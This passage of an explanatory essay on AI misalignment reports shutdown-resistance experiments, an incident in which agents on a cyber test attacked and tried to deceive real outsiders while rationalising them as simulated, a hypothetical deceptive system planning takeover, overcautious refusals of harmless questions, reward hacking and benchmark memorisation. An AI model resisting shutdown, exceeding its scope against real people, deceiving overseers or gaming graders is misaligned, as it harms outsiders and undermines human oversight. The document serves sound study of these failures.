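| Clearer wording removes the failure | The model learned to misread clear words, but other words reach the intended goal | The instruction was underspecified |
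| The failure remains | The problem lies in the model: its interpretation, its reward or its skill | The instruction was underspecified, and something else is wrong too |

The top-left cell is easy to overlook because a user who rewords an instruction and gets the right result will naturally conclude that the original wording caused the problem.

The new wording should also add nothing that a competent reader did not already know. If it adds a new instruction, a change in behaviour shows that the model follows that instruction, but not how it understood the original one. One safeguard is to try several wordings that mean the same thing to human readers. If the failure rate differs greatly among them, the model is responding to something other than their meaning.

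A failure may also be missing from the test only because it is rare. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 11% for 25.

### Orders to allow a shutdown

Researchers have found that some language models, when told partway through a task that the machine running them would shut down, acted to prevent the shutdown so they could finish. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from unclear instructions.

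In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. They asked the model to solve a series of maths problems and submit the answers together. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut the machine down. Allowing the shutdown would prevent it from submitting its answers, so it could not follow both instructions. The researchers varied what they told the model about shutdown in advance and ran each version 1,000 times.

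| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |

In these figures, any next step except requesting another problem counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. In some earlier runs the model had stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to comply, so the last version also told it to keep requesting problems. At least some of the remaining 16% was therefore honest confusion about how to comply.

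The researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. They also tested the priority wording on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with and without the threat of replacement, and saw no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often the models resisted shutdown, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

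The two results are compatible. The 97% is a maximum over many combinations of model and prompt, while the Google DeepMind result covers three models and one way of stating the priority. The measures also differ, since Schlatter and colleagues counted active interference and the Google DeepMind team counted any delay.

The order not to interfere also doesn't state what should happen if the task requires interfering, whereas the order that shutdown takes priority does. This could explain why the priority order worked better, but it is a weak excuse for the 97%. Someone told to finish a report and not to open a locked cabinet understands that the ban still applies if the last figures are in the cabinet. A competent reader would treat the ban on interfering the same way.

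Two further findings suggest that the models' learned interpretations matter as well as the instructions' wording. The Google DeepMind team tried clarified prompts written by Palisade Research, the non-profit where Schlatter and colleagues work, and found them less effective than its own, although both asked for the same thing. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Moving the instruction does not make it less clear, and if anything it should count for more in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules.

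The main objection to the ambiguity explanation is that a model's obedience to a clearer order does not show what caused its earlier behaviour. A driver who speeds past a sign but brakes at the sight of a police car understood the sign. Suppose a model gives finishing its task a weight of 3, an ordinary order to allow shutdown 2, and an order that explicitly takes priority 5, and does whatever has the most weight. It will resist shutdown under the ordinary order and allow it under the stronger one, even though it understands both.

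The Google DeepMind researchers had a further piece of evidence. In a control experiment, they sent the shutdown order only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time. That result bears on some explanations more than others:

| Explanation | Ordinary order, mid-task | Priority order, mid-task | Order after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads which order comes first | Resists | Complies | Complies |
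| The model understands, but finishing the task outweighs an ordinary order | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| The model puts its own survival above any order | Resists | Resists | Resists |

The three models' behaviour is strong evidence against the last explanation, at least in this setting, though the models could still have a mild preference for survival that orders easily override. Their behaviour does not distinguish misreading from task pressure, because both explanations predict the same result in every column.

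Gemini's written reasoning contains signs of both task pressure and misreading. In every non-compliant run with the advance warning, the model wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress, which fits task pressure. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle, which fits misreading. Without the warning, it wrote this in 33% of non-compliant runs.

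A more direct approach is to put the model in the same situation and ask which instruction takes priority. A model that answers correctly but still resists has not simply misunderstood the instruction. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this approach to investigate a more serious failure.

### An attack on someone outside the test

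In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

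Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, but did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It explained that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

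These gaps do not explain the behaviour well. A professional security tester does not need a written rule against attacking strangers, just as a household robot should not need one against smashing lamps. A tester who found the task impossible within its scope would report the problem. AISI also points out that agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

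A better excuse would be that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. A simulated network can have simulated users, and during the attack the model called the people it was targeting "personas". In some earlier incidents at Anthropic, the instructions gave Claude a basis for this kind of mistake, because they said it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI describes no such false assurance in its own case.

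### Replaying the incident with clearer information

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it. In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, along with a technical report that tested this. The report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in a simulation so that nothing the model did could reach the internet.

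An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because the full record becomes too long to process. The researchers took the summary from just before the main attack and replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones. They also added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. One stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target. They then gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

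After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications did not change how often it continued the attack, and with all 16 it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion when asked but attacked anyway, so a missing fact cannot explain the attacks in these replays. An explicit ban cut the number of runs with an attack from 25 to 3, but the objection from the shutdown dispute applies here too. The drop shows that a direct ban usually outweighed whatever was driving the attack, but it does not show that the model attacked because there was no ban. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and a competent reader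 would not have attacked in any run.

As an attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated, so it was not simply ignoring a truth it had recognized. The researchers had another model judge whether anything Mythos 5 had seen since the summary supported this belief. It judged that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs and supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in only one.

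Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, though the model was released in June 2026. It also argued that a properly designed exercise would not require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

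In terms of the function h, Mythos 5 seems to have learned an interpreter that tends to choose whichever reading lets it finish the task. Training that rewards finished tasks could cause this, since a convenient misreading would get the same reward as a correct reading when both led to the same result. The researchers suggest a similar cause but call their evidence indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would explain why the model's answers were better than its actions.

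The replays have some weaknesses as a rewording test. The researchers put the clarifications in the agent's own summary, whereas limits on scope usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message. The summary also still listed further moves against the maintainer among its next steps, which contradicted the clarification that the maintainer was off limits. A careful person would have stopped to resolve the contradiction, but rewriting the original instruction would have been a cleaner test. The same 16 facts might have had more effect in the system prompt, although the shutdown experiments suggest that this can't be assumed.

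A replay is also a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right to conclude that nobody could get hurt. In 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, but that is too few to explain an attack rate of 100%. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that the researchers left that model out of their main comparison.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A single question is therefore not a reliable way to tell how a model understands its situation.

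### Two reasons for leaving outsiders alone

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated challenges to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Mythos 5 carried an attack on an outsider through to the final stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5.

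A low attack rate does not prove that a model has understood its task. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is what a developer would hope to see.

But these newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model might have learned to interpret every task as excluding attacks on outsiders, or to do so only when the situation looks like a test. Both interpretations lead to the same behavior when the model suspects a test, so those runs cannot show which one the newer models learned.

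## Wrong reward or underspecified training

A model can pursue the wrong goal because its reward reinforced the wrong behaviour, or because its training fit more than one goal and it learned one that nobody intended. Alignment researchers usually call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Richard Ngo, 2022) gives a simple test for telling the two apart. Researchers train a model until it earns high reward, then move it to a new environment. If it does something competent but undesirable there, they score that behaviour with the original reward. The failure is outer misalignment if the score is high, because the reward favours bad behaviour, and inner misalignment if the score is low, because the model is pursuing something other than the reward. By this test, the boat that circled a lagoon for points is an outer failure and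 the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an inner one.

### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz with two stories to classify. In the simpler story, an AI system writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Human programmers review each one, and the system earns a reward when they merge it. Throughout training, the programmers correctly judge whether each pull request is useful. After deployment, the system forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

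In the deception story, the beginning and end are the same, but the system had noticed it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into trusting it, while already planning to take over the world.

Most of the researchers called the plain story outer misalignment, and almost all called the deception story inner misalignment. But the deception story is the plain story with more detail. If the deception story is inner misalignment, the plain story can't definitely be outer misalignment, because the system in that story may also have been deceiving its trainers.

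The answers are consistent if the researchers were judging what was likely. Someone who thinks deception unlikely can say that the plain story is probably an outer failure, just as someone can say that a bird probably flies while knowing that a penguin doesn't. One reader told Shah that this was roughly their reasoning. Shah doubts that it explains most of the answers, since most people would probably find deception fairly likely after hearing what the system did. The researchers also changed their minds quickly once they discussed the stories.

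### What the reward would have been

Shah considers several ways to classify such failures. In the first, outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers want and the objective they build in, and inner misalignment is a gap between that built-in objective and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. This classification closely resembles Rudner and Toner's scheme of ideal, design and revealed specifications.

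Classifying the failure as inner or outer requires knowing which objective the designers built in. In the quiz, it could be that a programmer finds the pull request useful, or that a programmer merges it. The two always agreed in training and differ only when someone forces programmers to merge useless code. The failure is inner if the designers rewarded usefulness, because the useless code would receive no reward, and outer if they rewarded merging, because it would receive full reward. The label therefore depends on what the reward would have been in a situation that never came up in training.

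That hypothetical reward cannot have influenced the model. Suppose two developers train warehouse robots on the same scenes, with the red box always on the top shelf, and use the same network and seed. Developer A's code gives a point for the red box and developer B's gives a point for the top box:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The code gives a point for | The red box | The top box |
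| Reward for the top box in training | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for any other box in training | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the top box when the red one is lower down | 0 | 1 |
| Label if the robot always takes the top box | Inner | Outer |

Each action in training earns the same reward under both reward functions, so the two developers get robots with identical weights. Yet comparing objectives gives the same failure two labels. The outer label would also mislead developer B about how to fix the robot. Correcting the code and retraining on the same scenes would produce the same robot, so the scenes also have to vary.

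CoinRun has a clear answer because everyone agrees on the code that defines its reward. Anyone can move the coin, run the code and see that it rewards reaching the coin and not the end wall. Human approval, however, can be measured in several ways. A researcher could ask the programmers in advance whether they would merge a useless print statement, ask them while the system is coercing them, or give them a week to study the code first. These methods can give different answers about the same pull request, and the original training doesn't determine which one to use. Ngo points out that the more the new environment differs from the old one, the more reasonable ways there are to extend the reward, even for human evaluators.

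A reward written in code can also be unclear if the system can tamper with the computer that runs it. The tampered code returns a high reward where the original would have returned a low one. Ngo puts such cases in a separate category.

### Good feedback and root causes

A second way to classify failures is by the training feedback alone. A failure is outer if the feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. The failures in both warehouse examples are inner by this definition, since each developer rewarded only deliveries of the red box. A developer can respond to an outer failure by correcting the feedback, but an inner failure calls for more varied training or a different inductive bias.

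But people can disagree about what good feedback is. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both quiz stories are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons, the deception story becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to trick them. The plain story is then ambiguous, because it doesn't include the system's reasons. The rule also needs a threshold for mistakes, since programmers who check a million pull requests will approve a few bad ones, and it is unclear how many bad approvals would make a later failure outer.

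Steven Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) uses the distinction but limits it mainly to what Byrnes calls behaviourist rewards, which depend on what a system does, not on what it is thinking. They include almost every reward in the reinforcement learning literature, from winning at chess to balancing a pole. Such a reward is the same whether the system acts for good or bad reasons, so it can only be judged by the behaviour it rewards. Both quiz stories are then inner failures, because training never rewarded a useless pull request.

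This is a reasonable answer to the quiz, but it sets aside rewards that depend on a system's thoughts. For example, a developer could use a tool that reads a network's internal activity and lower the reward when the tool finds signs of deception. Byrnes accepts that the two categories sometimes break down for such rewards. The distinction is therefore clearest for behaviourist rewards, which Byrnes believes would always produce badly misaligned AI of the brain-like kind that the essay is about.

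Inner alignment isn't always desirable either. Byrnes defines it as accuracy in estimating how much reward a plan will bring. If a system could get an enormous reward by hacking its own reward signal, perfectly accurate estimates would make that plan very attractive to it. A developer should prefer a system that underestimates the plan's reward, even though this counts as inner misalignment.

A third way to classify failures is by root cause. Ngo suggests asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were mainly responsible, and measuring this by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and inner if the network's inductive biases favoured the bad behaviour so strongly that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. CoinRun is again an inner failure. The coin and the end wall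 always appeared together in the original levels, so giving different rewards for reaching them could not have taught the agent to tell them apart.

Shah objects that a failure often has no single root cause. Suppose the red box is on the top shelf in 98% of a robot's training scenes, and in the other 2%, where it is elsewhere, a glitch gives a point for any box. Looking for red and taking the top box both earn full reward, and the robot learns to take the top box because its network learns positions more readily than colours. If a little variety in the training scenes affects the robot as it did the CoinRun agents, fixing the glitch would make it look for red. A network that learned colours more readily would also look for red, even with the glitch. By Ngo's measure this is an outer failure, because so few rewards need correcting, but a developer who found it easier to change the network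 could blame its inductive bias instead. Ngo calls the classification rough, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a model does.

### Is every failure to generalise an outer failure?

Others have argued that CoinRun is an outer failure. John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, takes outer alignment to mean that any system that does well in training will also do well in deployment. Under this definition, if a policy that misbehaves in deployment was optimal in training, the objective and the training environment together selected a bad policy, and the failure is outer. If the policy was not optimal, the training method failed to find the best one. When outer alignment holds, inner failures can therefore come only from imperfect optimization.

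Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce in their ancestral environment. A desire for birth control didn't reduce reproduction there because people had no pills, so it is an outer failure, like the one in CoinRun. Masturbation is an inner failure because it was possible in that environment and presumably wasted a little effort, so a better optimizer would have removed it.

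In the discussion below Wentworth's post, Ngo objected that no training environment can match deployment exactly, so in practice almost every problem would count as outer. Wentworth replied that training can prepare a system for changes without reproducing them all. Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the two terms, defines outer alignment by the reward alone. A reward is outer-aligned if every policy that is optimal under it behaves well, given unlimited data that include every situation the system will meet in deployment. CoinRun's reward is outer-aligned in this sense, because the best agent on levels where the coin can be anywhere goes to the coin. Deception is always an inner failure by this definition, since a deceptive system must misbehave in at least one of the situations it meets in deployment.

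They largely meant different things by the same words. Wentworth later added that the others counted errors of generalisation as inner failures by definition, and restated the argument to fit. In the new version, a system is aligned if its objective is right, it makes no errors of generalisation and training has fully optimised it. CoinRun fails the second condition, but with only two labels for three conditions, whether that is an outer or an inner failure is a matter of definition. In the terms used for training pipelines, Wentworth's original sense of outer misalignment covers both misspecified rewards and data that leave the goal open.

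Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, rejects the assumption that a reward should express what the designer wants. Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a developer might give a robot two points for red boxes on low shelves and one for those on the top shelf, to stop it from favouring the top shelf. The user doesn't care about shelves, so this reward misstates what the user wants, but it might produce a better robot than an accurate reward would. Showing that a reward was wrong therefore doesn't prove that it caused a failure.

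The labels can also lead people to infer too much from behaviour. When users reported that OpenAI's o3 model lied and cheated, many called this reward hacking. Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, pointed out that the examples came from deployment, where the model receives no reward. The model may have earned reward by lying and cheating in training, but the people using the term did not know whether it had.

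Shah concludes that the boat race and CoinRun are easy to classify but many other failures are not, and that the terms "outer" and "inner" are more useful for planning than for labelling. A developer can decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the system would misbehave. The developer can fix the misbehaviour by adding those situations to training or by changing the inductive bias. None of these steps requires deciding whether a past failure was outer or inner. Shah would rather drop both words and talk about feedback quality and data distribution. Byrnes still finds them a good starting point but does not expect the two problems to have separate solutions, because a tool that reads a system's thoughts could help with both.

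After a failure, it is most useful to check whether training ever rewarded the bad behaviour. Developers can do this from training records, without considering hypothetical rewards. The result helps them choose a repair, though it does not establish who was at fault.

### Reward models that agree until they matter

An underspecified pipeline can itself produce a misspecified reward. Nobody can write code that measures how helpful an answer is, so developers train a separate network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual training method assumes that a person facing prompt x prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability

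1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where r is the reward model's score. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. This underspecification is as harmless as swapping two neurons, but other kinds do harm. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains that a limited set of human choices cannot distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

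Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when only the seeds change. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different seeds, which also changed the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models had 3 billion parameters. The 25 of that size trained on summaries predicted people's choices on held-out data with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For the 25 trained on an assistant's answers, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points.

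The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 outputs from a language model. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties, but reward models with other pretraining seeds also scored the chosen outputs markedly lower than the model that chose them did. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more closely.

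The disagreements grew when Eisenstein and colleagues used a single reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model's outputs became less like those people had compared, and for these new outputs the human choices gave little evidence of the right score. In some runs, the reward kept rising while scores from a larger reward model, which the researchers used for evaluation, kept falling.

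In such a run, the language model's reward is misspecified because the data left the reward model's training underspecified. The failure can correctly be called outer, because poor outputs earned high rewards during the language model's training. It can also correctly be called inner, because the human choices may all have been sound and the reward model generalised badly from good feedback. The label depends on whether the reward model counts as part of the feedback or as part of the trained system.

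During training, the language model receives the reward model's scores for new outputs, whereas the rewards in Shah's quiz are hypothetical. An error in these scores can therefore change what the language model learns. Retraining it with another seed would not fix the error, so the developer has to improve the reward model, for example by asking people to compare the new outputs.

High accuracy on the original comparisons cannot rule out such errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret, one that does far worse than the best policy under the true reward. Lukas Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. If one training answer in a million looks like this, a reward model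 can give such answers the highest possible score while adding at most a millionth of the reward's range to its average error. A chatbot trained to maximize that reward could learn to give such answers.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error guarantees a good policy if the data cover every possible situation. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest situation, so it is too low to achieve for anything as varied as conversation. These worst-case results do not show how often ordinary training would produce such a bad reward model.

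### Averaging reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among a language model's summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one produced by the same language model without selection. This win rate was 85.3% on average for a single reward model, 87.3% for an average of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90% for an average of five with different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A separate language model that was not trained on those choices also rated the summaries chosen by averaged rewards more highly, but its ratings showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did.

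Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the reward models share. Suppose each model scores an answer b points too high, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 25 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.2, but the score is still b points too high on average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward, including any bias the reward models share.

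Eisenstein and colleagues found several mistakes that reward models shared, such as scoring lists too highly. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the human comparisons were lists, but this rose to about 50% after training on the averaged reward, or on each of three of its five members separately. Lists were equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the human choices gave no obvious reason to favour them. As in CoinRun, inductive bias seems to have led different runs to the same mistake.

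The summaries are different because the data did favour length, as the photographs of skin lesions favoured ink. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but training the language model on the averaged reward doubled their length, greatly exaggerating that preference. More seeds would not have fixed either problem.

The choice of pretrained model can also affect which answers a reward model favors, even after training on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier comparison of two reward models, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama, that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

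To check that the starting model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. In a pair trained on about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 preferences or more, and 100,000 did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they show that pretraining determined values that the preference data left unspecified. Unlike a seed, a starting model is a deliberate choice by the developer, and it shifts the reward in a consistent direction.

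Checking a trained model against a second reward model can reveal a misspecified reward. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) did this with language models meant to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, and the second one penalized them. The disagreement could come from differences in the two reward models' data or design, so it does not by itself show that either one's training was underspecified. But it shows the developer which answers a person should review, and anyone can see that refusing the yogurt question is wrong.

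## When the task description and the grader disagree

A grader is whatever test, program, model or person determines whether an output counts as success. When a developer scores code by running it against tests, the tests are the grader. A programming task therefore defines success both in its written description and in its tests, and the two can disagree, even though tests seem much safer than a reward model.

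### A written issue and hidden tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a programmer fixed with a pull request. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix, but it does not see the tests. To solve the task, it must write code that passes the tests that came with the original fix, as well as older tests that check that nothing else has broken.

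Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the scikit-learn library. The user who filed the issue points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to show a warning with exact wording, including two version numbers. The maintainers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the model cannot read.

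OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each task. At least one reviewer found the description seriously underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one found that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The 500 tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so faulty tasks had caused some of GPT-4o's earlier failures.

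### Two tasks that correct code fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports many flaws that the reviewers had missed. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original code that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

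One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user asks for the tool's diagrams to show the types programmers have written in their code, so that an entry might read "a : String". The original fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model can make the diagrams show exactly what the user asked for and still fail, because the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagram.

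One task with wide tests comes from the mathematics library sympy. The function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. In the issue's example, a = 17² = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, so 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 and the answer should include 0. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed this problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

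OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that met every requirement in the descriptions but none of the unstated ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

### Passing by memory

Some models did better on the flawed tasks than they should have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests use a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The projects and their release notes are public, and the model's training data evidently included them.

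To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini produced one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, and each solves 376 of the 418 tasks outside the flawed 82. One solves none of the flawed tasks and scores 75.2%. The other has memorized enough to pass 31 of them and scores 81.4%. The 6.2-point difference is about as large as the improvement in the best score over the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

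### Underspecified prompt or overly strict test

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and in July 2026 it audited that one too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

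The problems fell mainly into four categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on details the prompt does not give | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests check and nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete fix can pass | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

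The investigating agents could search each project's code, so they could in effect apply the competent-reader test by separating a true gap from one that nearby files would fill.

In February, OpenAI had called the category of underspecified prompts "wide tests". The sympy task fits either name, because its tests check two repairs that its description leaves out. The two faults often occurred together in the 2024 review. Reviewers found fault with the description in 38.3% of tasks and with the tests in 61.1%, but OpenAI dropped only 68.3% for any reason. At least 38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3 = 31.1% of tasks must therefore have had both faults, about four-fifths of those with an underspecified description.

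Whether to change the task description or the grader depends on what the person wanted. The user who reported the pylint problem wanted types in the diagrams and had no reason to care what a function was called, so the description is fine and the test should check the diagrams instead. If other programs already relied on a function called `get_annotation`, the name would be part of what the user wanted, and the description should include it.

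In the sympy task, the description comes from an issue whose author wanted one repair, while the tests come from a pull request whose author wanted three. The benchmark's designers could add the missing issues to the description or remove the extra tests, depending on which job they want the model to do. However, a description that lists everything the tests check can reveal how the original programmer solved the problem.

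Models can pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the pipeline's count, and only 482 by the engineers' count. It must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. The engineers most often named them as the problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. The flaws therefore raise the score as well as lower it, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct it.

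### Training on a grader that disagrees

Developers also use tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a mismatch affects what the model learns as well as its score. If the pylint tests are the reward, it is misspecified, because a clumsy solution with the right function name gets full reward while a cleaner one with a different name gets none. Low-coverage tests cause a similar problem by rewarding code that only appears to work. Training on such rewards can teach a model to hack them, meaning to get the reward without doing the intended task.

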